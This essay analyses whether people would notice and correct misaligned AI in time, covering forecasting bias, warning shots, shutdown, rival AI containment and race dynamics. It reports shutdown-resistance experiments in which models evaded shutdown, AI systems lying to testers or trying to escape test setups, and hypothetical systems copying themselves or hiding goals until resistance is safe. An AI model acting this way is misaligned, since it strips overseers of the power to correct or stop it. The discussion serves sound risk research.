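The sample would have to be drawn from warnings rather than disasters. A researcher might take every warning of a large disaster in certain newspapers and official reports over, say, thirty years, including forgotten ones. For each warning, the researcher would record whether it was conditional, how likely the disaster was said to be and by when, and how the writer expected people to respond. The expected response matters most, because sleepwalk bias is the gap between that and the response that followed. If disasters with an average forecast of 60% happened only 30% of the time, the forecasters were too pessimistic, but perhaps only because they had overestimated the hazard.

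Many old warnings are too vague to score. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock complains that experts use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Suppose that 40% of the disasters described this way took place. The experts were too pessimistic if they meant 80% and too optimistic if they meant 20%. Tetlock also warns of hindsight bias, which would affect a researcher judging what would have happened if nobody had acted.

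The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a small, informal version of the test, because people had written down dated predictions. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020; "X-risks" are existential risks) compares some of them with the situation a few months later. Many of these predictions come from LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the writing about AI catastrophe also appears.

On 1 March 2020, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai predicted that half the world would catch COVID-19 and that 190 to 760 million people would die. On 19 March, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that governments could succeed by copying only a few features of China's policy. Two months later, New Zealand, Germany and several other countries had suppressed the virus with roughly that approach. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown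 well enough, but compliance was higher than they expected.

According to the post, the common error was to underrate how forcefully people would react once the danger was close. Although governments had planned badly and started late, European lockdowns cut the average number of people each infected person infected to between 0.6 and 0.8, and an epidemic shrinks when that number is below one. In the United States, which had no coordinated policy, the number hovered around one. People grew careful when cases rose and relaxed when cases fell. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, another forecaster who missed this effect admits that it may seem foreseeable only in hindsight.

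This is decent evidence that some worried forecasters underrated human reactions, but the sample is not representative, because the post was written to explain a surprise and so collects predictions that went wrong. Part of the error also came from medical estimates. Early data suggested that 10–20% of infected people would need a hospital bed, and a later estimate was 4.4%. That helps explain why the predicted death tolls were too high, but not why people believed lockdowns were impossible.

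Better-calibrated forecasters seem to have avoided the mistake. According to the post, the forecasting site Metaculus and superforecasters consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. If anything, that was slightly too hopeful, since the official count stayed below that figure but estimates that include unreported deaths exceed it. The post was written in mid-2020, and the virus went on to infect most of humanity, so people's reaction delayed the spread more than it stopped it. The delay was still valuable because many people had received a vaccine by the time the virus had spread that far.

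In March 2020, Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* drew the gloomier lesson that the clear failure to prepare "doesn't bode well" for larger risks. Both lessons can be true, since people prepared poorly for the pandemic but reacted strongly once they could see the danger. For AI, a good deal depends on whether the danger becomes visible while a strong reaction can still help.

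### Barnett's charge against AI risk stories

In November 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a criticism similar to Schubert's, specifically about AI risk. He wrote in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that many stories about AI catastrophe rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In these stories, society fails to see the danger until it is too late or does little about it.

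His clearest example is a story by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn about the coming decades. In the passage Barnett quotes, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, one AI model tries to escape its data centre after attempting to found a cult, and a medical AI hacks a large computer cluster. The public worries for a few days, but the news is "as quickly forgotten as an oil spill in the 2010s". Barnett agrees with Schubert that this is implausible. An oil spill is a familiar kind of accident, and one spill doesn't make people expect many others. People would be far more frightened by harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year.

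The second example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. The essay draws on an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students in groups often did nothing because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for AGI, and that there would never be a time before the end when people could discuss its imminent arrival without fear of looking stupid or frightened.

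That last claim has not held up, as Christiano's public lecture in Toronto shows. But the essay was also a warning in Schubert's sense, meant to make readers act sooner. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay's prediction that people who wait for an alarm will at best act too late to help much, and will "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

Barnett thinks the assumption that people will not react comes from an older picture of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team working on "a brain in a box in a basement", whose program learns to rewrite itself and soon surpasses everyone. Governments would have no reason to regulate such a project, because it would have no visible effect on the world until the end. Instead, AI has arrived as a product that a great many people use. JWS, a commenter on Barnett's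 post, offered a different explanation. Many early writers on AI risk were San Francisco Bay Area libertarians who expected little of governments in general, and JWS thought they had carried this expectation over to AI.

By the time Barnett wrote, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety (which President Trump revoked in January 2025), Britain had announced a summit, Congress had held a hearing, and prominent scientists had signed a statement about extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects. Judging by the timing, he thought the response was caused more by the new language models than by any campaign by people already worried about AI. Those people still seem to misjudge the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that frustration with AI companies and their billionaire executives is more widespread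 than the AI safety community seems to realise.

### Ignoring the danger or failing to stop it

Barnett's evidence counts against arguments that depend on people ignoring the danger. It counts much less against arguments in which people take the danger seriously but still do too little. The arguments discussed so far make quite different assumptions about how people will respond.

| Argument | What it assumes about people | What more attention would change |
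|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2011, the brain in a basement | Outsiders see nothing until the last weeks or hours | A lot, if it came before the breakthrough |
| Hobbhahn | The public forgets incidents, and officials try to respond but can't keep up | Some of the story |
| Cotra | Companies do ordinary safety work and lack measures against deceptive systems | A lot, if it produced those measures |
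| Carlsmith | Many people see the danger, and some developers go ahead anyway | Something, if it also restrained the least careful developers |
| Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 | Somebody builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods | Nothing in the claim itself, but it might stop anybody from building it |

Even Hobbhahn's story depends less on inattention than the oil-spill line suggests. In *The next decades might be wild*, Hobbhahn (2022) imagines that by 2030 a couple of thousand people work full-time on AI alignment, and every basic AI course includes lectures on safety. The leading companies care about the problem. Officials want to bring AI under control, but are so busy with scams, hacking, privacy and liability lawsuits that they never pass any basic legislation. A few organisations inspect new models, but only superficially, because they lack the tools to do better. Voters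 in his story don't care about long-term risks, so inattention is part of the failure, but most of it comes from overwork, competition between companies and the ease with which a software company can move to another country.

Carlsmith's argument barely depends on people failing to notice the problem. He thinks it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably careful developers will know that their most capable systems are prone to seek power in some realistic circumstances. Others might still use such systems, for profit or military advantage or because they think the risk is small, and the careful developers would then feel pressure to keep up.

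An invented example shows how much the distinction matters. One forecaster sees a 50% chance that people ignore the danger. She thinks correction fails 90% of the time if they ignore it and 30% of the time if they take it seriously, so her overall estimate of failure is 60%. Another forecaster sees only a 10% chance that people ignore the danger. He thinks correction fails 90% of the time if they ignore it and 80% of the time even if they take it seriously, so his overall estimate is 81%. Suppose Barnett then convinces both of them that people will certainly take the danger seriously. Her estimate falls from 60% to 30%, while his falls only from 81% to 80%.

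The second forecaster could accept that governments will panic, pass strict laws and delay superintelligence by twenty years. If he thinks nobody will have learned how to align it by then, he will expect the delay mainly to postpone the catastrophe. He might be wrong about alignment, but that would not be sleepwalk bias, because he does expect people to react.

Barnett answers this kind of pessimist by putting the chance at 60–90% that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated world, question it after altering its internal settings to make it "drunk", or use a second model as a lie detector. They might also study its internal workings for hidden motives, or create many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one exposes the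 rest. He reasoned that people often listen to experts, that AI would improve gradually enough for experts to study its failures, and that people would naturally care about AI not killing everyone.

The forecast has eight years left. If it comes true, legislators will have paid attention to a subtle part of the problem, which would seriously undermine the assumption of inattention. The tests might still not work, though, and Barnett said he was not claiming any of these methods was foolproof.

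He was more worried about bad regulation than about none. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in 1998. The act made it illegal to get around digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who infringed no copyright, and some critics say that it made computers less secure by discouraging research into cryptography. He also accepted that governments might act aggressively on AI and barely change the chance of extinction, either because they designed the rules poorly or because alignment is too hard for any normal amount of regulation to be enough. He saw no strong evidence that alignment is that hard, but someone who thinks it is could still agree with everything he wrote about how people will react.

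## What has to go right for a problem to be noticed and fixed in time?

People can take a danger seriously and still fail to remove it. Four things have to go right before they correct a misaligned AI system, and correction fails if any one of them goes wrong:

- detection: somebody sees evidence that the system is acting against its designers' intentions;
- consensus: enough of the people who can decide what to do accept what the evidence means;
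- capacity: those people have the technical and political means to stop the system or remove the cause;
- timeliness: they finish before the harm is permanent.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that a model has copied itself to a rented server. Her managers have to accept that the model did this because it was pursuing a goal, not because of a badly written script. They need a way to delete the copy and train the next model differently, and enough authority to delay a product while they do it. They also have to finish before the model makes copies that nobody can find.

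People may all see the damage without knowing that AI caused it. *Infinite Potential*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which players acted as senior officials on the US National Security Council and advised the president on a global cyberattack. RAND told them only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and gave no motive. Establishing who was behind the attack was one of the main things the players needed in order to shape an international response. The designers chose the delay, so it doesn't show how long a real investigation would take. Carlsmith writes that an AI system might also avoid notice by working where few people are watching, using a shell company or impersonating humans. Scientific research and manufacturing would be harder to hide because they take a lot of equipment.

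Consensus doesn't require everyone to agree. Harms doubts that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen will ever be worried enough to want a global ban on superintelligence, but governments could impose one without Andreessen's agreement. How hard it is to reach consensus depends on how many companies and countries have to comply. The people deciding also have to agree on a remedy, which may be harder than agreeing that there is a problem. In an interview that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky observed that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, even though both were honest humans. He expected people to have even more trouble judging an alignment method that came from an AI.

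Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is a discouraging sign about the technical capacity to fix problems. Political capacity is harder to judge. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a survey in early 2025 in which 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They were not very optimistic that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they grew more sceptical as the rounds went on. The findings suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

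The panel was small, and a frightening incident could change what is politically possible. Carlsmith thinks humanity has sometimes held back from technologies it had reasons to pursue. It has avoided human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons, and he suspects that a forecaster in 1950 would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further by 2021 than they did.

### Harms's five conditions

Harms criticised Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of a 60% chance of a shutdown after a near miss, and drew up a similar list in which five things have to go right.

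| Harms's condition | Where it falls in the four parts |
|---|---|
| The AI is scary | Detection, because there has to be something to see |
| People notice | Detection |
| They band together to stop it | Consensus, and the political side of capacity |
| They win | Capacity and timeliness |
| They keep the technology banned more or less permanently | Capacity, for as long as the danger lasts |

The last condition, that whatever people do has to keep working, is easy to overlook. Deleting one system leaves everyone else able to build another.

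If each condition has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To reach the blogger's 60%, which Harms calls "insanely overconfident", each condition would need a chance of about 90%. Two people could therefore agree on the list but reach very different overall estimates because they differ by ten percentage points on each condition, and nobody has data good enough to tell 80% from 90%.

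This calculation multiplies five chances of success, which could make survival look less likely than it is. Harms himself makes the same kind of objection elsewhere in the same essay, where he accuses Bentham's Bulldog of making catastrophe look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for this mistake.

As with Carlsmith's premises, people estimating the chance of each step may forget to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. A world that has noticed the danger and united against it probably has good institutions, which also make it more likely to win. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that institutions are good and each of the five conditions has a 95% chance of holding, and a one-in-three chance that they are poor and each condition has a 50% chance. Each condition then has an 80% chance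 overall. Multiplying those five chances together gives 33%, but the actual chance that all five hold is about 53%, because good institutions make every condition more likely.

People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Harms imagines somebody who estimates the chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and picks 99% every time because it feels reasonable. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. An estimate of 80% chosen because it sounds moderate has the same weakness.

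Some items on the list may not be necessary. The ban Bentham's Bulldog had in mind would slow development until researchers solved alignment, and could then end. A company that catches a problem early might also fix it without the rest of the world acting together.

Multiplying still gives the right answer, 33%, if each 80% already takes the earlier conditions into account and all five are necessary. Carlsmith also warns that merging many steps into one can hide how much has to go right. For example, the outcome to which Bentham's Bulldog assigns 60% looks more demanding once a reader sees what it includes.

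### More than one chance

People may get several chances to fix the problem, because they could survive one incident without fixing its cause and try again after the next. If each of three attempts independently has a 33% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

But the same obstacle might defeat all three attempts. Perhaps nobody knows how to build an aligned system, or two rival governments will never trust each other. Suppose there is a 60% chance that such an obstacle blocks every attempt, and that without it each attempt succeeds 82% of the time. A single attempt still has a 33% chance of success (0.4 × 0.82), but three attempts have only about a 40% chance. The two extra attempts add seven percentage points, when they would have added 37 if the attempts had been independent.

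The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply this reasoning to all of humanity's defences in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each defence is a slice with holes and a disaster gets through only where the holes line up. Their four slices are scientific barriers that keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban on developing such AI, alignment, and oversight, which means that people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goal is to destroy humanity. Any one of these defences is enough if it holds. But several may fail together, because a government too weak to enforce a ban may also be too weak to enforce monitoring.

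Facing dangerous systems repeatedly can hurt as well as help. If people only catch them one at a time and never remove the cause, they have to succeed every time. A monitoring scheme that catches each dangerous system with 99% probability has only a 37% chance of catching a hundred in a row. Raising that chance to 90% would require catching each one with about 99.9% probability. Cappelen and colleagues argue that arbitrarily powerful systems would require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

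### The race against the danger

To act in time, people must put a remedy into effect before the danger becomes irreversible. Suppose that, after the first clear evidence, they need three months to investigate, six to agree on what the evidence means, twelve to develop a remedy and six to put it into effect. They will be too late if the danger becomes irreversible in less than 27 months.

Nobody knows when the danger would arrive. A simple way to model this is an exponential distribution, which assumes that the danger is equally likely to arrive in any coming month as long as it hasn't arrived yet. If the response takes L months and the danger takes m months to arrive on average, then:

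P(in time) = e^(−L/m)

If a response takes 27 months and the danger takes an average of 36 months to arrive, the chance of being in time is e^(−0.75), or 47%, where e is a constant of about 2.718. People are late more often than not, even though the average wait is nine months longer than they need, because a few very long waits pull the average up. Half of all waits are shorter than 25 months. If the average falls to 18 months, the chance of being in time drops to 22%.

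| Response time | Average wait of 72 months | Average wait of 36 months | Average wait of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 18 months | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 27 months | 69% | 47% | 22% |
| 36 months | 61% | 37% | 14% |

The odds of fixing a problem in time depend only on the ratio between how long the danger takes to arrive and how long people take to respond, so if the danger comes twice as fast, people have to respond twice as fast to keep the same odds. Carlsmith notes that people can decide to recall a product quickly, whereas a treaty could take years.

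Faster AI progress leaves less time between the first misbehaviour that worries people and the arrival of systems capable enough to do permanent harm. The sharpest acceleration might come from AI systems that do AI research, since each improvement could speed up the next. In 2021, Carlsmith considered it a very open question whether this would happen and how quickly.

Automated research could speed up the response too, but probably not all of it. Suppose it halves the average wait to 18 months and the time needed to develop a remedy from twelve months to six. The response then takes 21 months, and the chance of being in time is 31%. Even if AI systems produced a remedy instantly, the remaining 15 months of investigating, agreeing and putting it into effect would leave the chance at 43%, still below the 47% people had before anything got faster. To improve on that 47%, they would need AI to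 help them agree and act sooner as well.

Carlsmith also expects rapid progress to disrupt society, which would presumably slow governments down. He expects it to make a short lead more valuable too, because a developer three months ahead of its rivals has a much larger advantage when a lot changes in three months. A misaligned AI system would likewise gain more from a short lead over the systems people use to defend themselves.

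The exponential model is crude and may overstate the risk in the first few months. If the earliest evidence comes from a weak system, nothing irreversible may be possible for a while. Suppose this safe period lasts a year and the average wait after it is 24 months. The average total wait is still 36 months, but the chance of fixing the problem in time rises from 47% to 54%. People can also delay the danger while they work on a remedy. If every developer that mattered stopped for six months, there would be only 21 months in which the danger could arrive before the remedy was in place, which would raise the chance in the original example to 56%.

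### Could people just switch it off?

Switching a system off takes much less time than redesigning it. Many arguments for AI catastrophe assume that an attempt to switch it off would fail, because staying on, like having power, helps with almost any goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this assumption needs much more support. A system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would frustrate many of them.

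Thorstad also thinks that a shutdown request from worried people would give the system evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so a system that cares about avoiding disaster would have a reason to comply. He compares this to his dog, who would eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. This argument works only for systems that care enough about people or their preferences, and someone who expects severe misalignment will doubt that they do. Thorstad replies that this is itself a strong claim that somebody has to defend.

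Experimental evidence on whether AI models resist shutdown is limited. In the most thorough experiment Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over everything else reduced its resistance to 2%. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, resistance in three leading models disappeared when researchers explained how to comply.

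Thorstad reads most of this as evidence against widespread resistance. The models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think that the shutdown mattered. None of them was doing anything harmful, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a system would do if stopping it were important. The most capable models often resisted before they got clear instructions, which is less reassuring, and all of them are now well behind the leading models.

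If a rogue system has already spread around the world, shutting it down requires far more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three last resorts: setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialised AI tools. In principle, a country could use any of them quickly and without waiting for others to agree, but the first two could do enormous damage to people who depend on electricity and the internet.

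### Would rival powers contain a rogue AI?

People might not need to switch off a rogue AI if rival institutions and other AI systems limited what it could do. Aschenbrenner (2021) argued for this in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's report that gives his views as of about July 2021. He pointed out that the world already contains powerful agents with bad or selfish aims, and that competition usually keeps them in check. His examples included China, which he described as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and Amazon, whose aims differ from humanity's but which society more or less manages to direct toward useful ends.

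Aschenbrenner expected a rogue AI to appear among many other advanced AI systems. Some would defend computer networks against it. Governments could also order their own systems to fight it, and he thought getting them to do so would be fairly easy even if alignment in general was hard. American and Chinese military systems, for instance, would be built to oppose each other, and only an extreme failure would make them join forces against humanity.

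Governments could also use conventional military force, since AI depends on computing power. Aschenbrenner suggested that the US Navy could intercept shipments of chips and that missiles could destroy a rogue system's data centres. He also thought modern societies were, if anything, too cautious about new technology. During the pandemic, regulators suspended a Covid-19 vaccine because of extremely rare side effects. He expected similar caution about AI, including a willingness to take extraordinary steps against systems that went wrong.

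He thought that if an AI did damage on the scale of climate change, people would very likely stop it before it could take over. He made exceptions for an AI that suddenly became far more capable than everything else, and for many systems that deceived people in a coordinated way for years. His 20% probability for Carlsmith's fifth premise mostly covers takeovers that would be catastrophic.

Carlsmith's main reply in the review is that rival AI systems could hold each other in check without helping humans. No single human rules the world, and human institutions compete fiercely, but chimpanzees still have no power over what happens. He imagines several equally matched AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. None can defeat the others, but people could still lose control to all of them together. Competition protects people only if they and the AI systems they control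 are strong enough to compete.

People would be strong enough to fix the problem if they could build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones. Without such aligned systems, they would have to rely on other advantages, such as control of computer chips, existing armies, or misaligned systems that still do useful work for them. Carlsmith thinks these would be a temporary fix at best if AI kept improving. Much of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner seems to be about how long the advantages would last.

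He is also less confident about Aschenbrenner's specific methods. To make one misaligned system fight another, people have to control the first one well enough to be happy with the result, which is close to the problem they failed to solve. To help the first system win, they would also be tempted to give it more freedom and resources. A system needs much less computing power to run than to train, and it might get that power by hacking into computers, buying time on them or persuading people to provide it. Officials might not be sure enough of the danger to launch missiles.

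Better defences could still change this balance. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting American infrastructure from attacks by a future superintelligence. If such defences worked, they would also protect against a criminal, a hostile state or an AI company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Alignment alone would not, because the system would be doing what its owner wanted.

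Defenders would have a harder job if safe systems were more expensive or less capable than unsafe ones. Researchers call this disadvantage an alignment tax. Carlsmith argues that it would handicap people using aligned AI to stop somebody else's misaligned AI. Thorstad gives a small example from Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they kept running, so that they would have no motive to resist shutdown. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. An ordinary agent presses it when a longer game offers more coins. An agent trained the new way chooses at random between a short game and a long one, so it can miss out on any number of coins. This was a toy problem, and the tax on a commercial system could be much smaller or larger.

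Even a strong defence can't respond to a problem that nobody has noticed. Carlsmith warns that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because open resistance would probably get it caught. It would have reason to resist once that became safer, for example after other misaligned systems had thrown society into disorder. Aschenbrenner doubted that many different AI systems would fail together because he thought they would have to collaborate on deceiving people from the start, but Carlsmith's scenario doesn't require that. If nobody knows how to align such systems, every developer's systems will be misaligned, and the same crisis could give many of them an opportunity to resist at once.

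He does accept part of the optimistic case. He expects that while misaligned AI systems are not yet overwhelmingly powerful, they will bargain with humans in complicated ways and won't unite against humanity as a single bloc. He finds this somewhat comforting.

Bargaining might leave people sharing power with AI systems they can't remove. A system might have too many backup copies to destroy, or control weapons that made fighting it too dangerous, and people might settle for confining it to a limited domain. They would have failed to correct the problem, but they would still have some power. Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by then and wonders how long such a settlement could last, because the system would still have reasons to seek more power and would keep getting opportunities. Even with a 2% chance of collapse each year, the settlement would have about a 36% chance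 of lasting fifty years.

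## Do warning shots lead to an adequate response?

People would have more time to fix a dangerous AI system if a weaker one had already revealed the problem. A warning shot is visible AI misbehaviour that is early or weak enough for people to survive and that gives evidence of a worse danger later. Much of the optimism about correction depends on warning shots happening and people acting on them.

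### The case for expecting a response

Weak systems are easier to stop than strong ones. Carlsmith observes that they are also more likely to misbehave where somebody will catch them, because they are worse at predicting what people will notice. So if AI improves gradually, the first systems that seek power will probably do it clumsily, for instance by telling lies that are easy to check. Researchers can also deliberately provoke such behaviour in settings where it can do no harm.

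In a 2020 passage that Carlsmith quotes, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual and the danger is real, people should see signs of the danger well before it becomes catastrophic. They then presumably "won't plough ahead creating systems that keep failing in this horrible, confusing way", he said, and they will have had plenty of warning to work on solutions.

The argument also depends on people responding usefully to the warning. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to set off what he calls corrective feedback loops. Companies recall products, legislators pass laws, governments sign agreements and engineers change their safety standards, making the next incident less likely. A frightening enough failure could even bring worldwide bans that seem out of the question today. He points out that if nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people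 would stop flying rather than keep crashing.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60% chance that people shut AI down after a near miss, and would be very surprised if AI went straight from harmless to destroying the world. Harms replies that hardly anybody denies there will be a period in between, but he doubts that the fear it causes will move enough people to shut AI down in time. Harms also asked what the smallest sufficient warning would be, and the blogger suggested the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise.

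### Why people might see the problem and still not fix it

Carlsmith thinks relying on warning shots is overoptimistic, even if AI improves gradually. One reason is that people may take the problem seriously and still not solve it. Developers may settle for a superficial fix that stops the observed misbehaviour but leaves its cause in place.

Another reason is that warnings may become rarer as AI becomes more capable, whether or not anyone has solved alignment. A more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people would detect, so it makes fewer of those. People who saw fewer incidents might conclude that their alignment methods were working, or that earlier systems had misbehaved only because they were stupid.

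There might not be many warnings. A system has to understand its situation fairly well to see that power would help it, and Carlsmith suspects that with much the same understanding it would also see that it should avoid getting caught. If systems gain both abilities at about the same time, the period of open misbehaviour could be very short even if AI as a whole improves slowly. Garfinkel's argument therefore requires both gradual progress and a reasonably long gap between the first systems that seek power and the first that hide it well. By 2025 AI models had lied to testers and tried to escape from laboratory set-ups, so there has been some gap, but nobody knows how long it will last.

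Carlsmith's remaining reason is that some developers will go ahead anyway. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees smarter than humans, which will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. Even if everyone knew the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance, a pandemic would create enormous pressure to ask them for a vaccine, and politicians who refused their help would lose to those who accepted it.

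Warning shots can still be useful. Carlsmith would rather they come early, when they are easier to control and leave more time to respond.

### Would any warning be big enough?

Nate Soares doubts that there will be a large warning. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), he argues that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He thinks that small improvements in the quality of thinking can produce large jumps in what that thinking can achieve. In an analogy he admits is poor, a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that fourteen-year-olds could finish in the same time. If AI developers crossed a gap like that in a weekend, they would skip the stage at which a system is dangerous enough to frighten governments but weak enough for governments to defeat.

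How much this matters depends on how long AI stays at that stage. Suppose trillion-dollar incidents happen once a year on average during that stage. The chance of at least one is then 86% if the stage lasts two years, but only 22% if it lasts three months.

Carlsmith had some sympathy with this point, and considered raising his 40% for the fifth premise because of it. Soares put the same premise at 95%. But they disagree less about what would follow an enormous disaster than you'd expect from those figures. Carlsmith describes a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before humanity regains control by turning off the internet and destroying many computers. He would expect research bans afterwards, and countries threatening to bomb one another's large computing clusters. Soares grants that this might be enough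 to change the course of AI research, but he doesn't expect a disaster to fall within such a narrow range.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree more about smaller warnings. Soares can imagine a company finding that its AI is drawing up plans to kill all humans, and retraining it until the plans no longer appear. Carlsmith expects "a substantially bigger freak-out". The AI incidents of 2026 showed that smaller warnings do occur, but none caused anything like a trillion dollars of damage, so they are weak evidence about the narrow range that worries Soares.

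### Learning the wrong lesson

In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a disaster people survive will almost certainly come from an AI far short of superintelligence. They think a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to react. People could then draw a lesson from the disaster that fits the weaker AI but makes the danger from superintelligence worse.

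Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist tricking an AI into helping design a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was bad people using AI, and that the world needs better AI to defend against the next pandemic. They might also say that the trick worked only because the AI was too dumb to see through it, so the remedy is a smarter AI. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this prediction may be too cynical.

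Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that people get used to warnings. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the same website, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise any alarm about AI, and raises it too early, so other people rightly dismiss it. When the technology improves and the alarm becomes justified, they dismiss it again, because they have come to believe that only foolish people worry about it. In their account, the first half of this process had already happened by 2025 with AI systems that deceived their testers or tried to remove limits on themselves, and the world had responded with "a collective shrug".

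The effect is plausible, but it seems less likely to hold for physical harm than for claims of sentience. Nobody can check whether a chatbot has feelings, so a second claim that it does adds little evidence. Stolen money or a hospital without power would be new evidence, and the victims would want something done about it. People were also far from indifferent to the incidents of 2026.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, tries to predict which events would produce an effective response. It sets eight conditions. The event has to be likely, early enough, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People also have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone has to have a suitable policy ready.

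An AI-assisted pandemic would shock people, but they might not blame AI. Scientists disagree about the origin of Covid-19, and it would be even harder to show that AI had helped somebody design a virus. AI would probably also help to develop the vaccine, which could make people want more AI. A cyberattack might be easier to trace to AI, but the obvious remedy would be to use AI to defend computer networks.

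The response to a warning shot may depend less on its technical seriousness than on how much it disrupts daily life. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They did no physical damage, but the company stopped the pipeline, drivers panicked and queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

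The post concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response. However, it leaves the case of an AI system going rogue by itself for future research. The hopeful argument is mainly about that case, in which people would find it hardest to blame anything other than the AI.

### A race that fear does not slow

Even a warning that everybody understands might not slow a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a game that first appeared in December 2025. Two players, such as the United States and China, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the winner takes everything. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is aligned and the winner gains V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and each player loses D. The expected payoffs are:

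Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Going second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines because the player who holds back suffers as much as the one who deploys. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves πV − I, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. All the values in the table are invented. V is 100, I is 10 and π is 60%, while D has one value before a warning shot and another after the shot convinces both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

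| | D = 200 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first | −30 | −350 |
| Going second | −80 | −400 |
| Advantage of going first | 50 | 50 |

Both players would do better if neither deployed, since each would then get zero. But a player who expects the other to deploy does better by deploying too, losing 30 instead of 80. Tan calls situations like this, where players deploy although they expect to lose by it, the "suicide region". When D is 200, the region covers values of V from about 17 to 150. When D is 1,000, it extends to about 683.

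A warning shot speeds up the race if each player believes that its own system is safer. Suppose each gives its own AGI a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's a 50% chance. If the perceived harm from a catastrophe, D, then rises from 200 to 1,000, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 150. The more a player fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to stop a rival it considers less careful from getting the technology first. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium.

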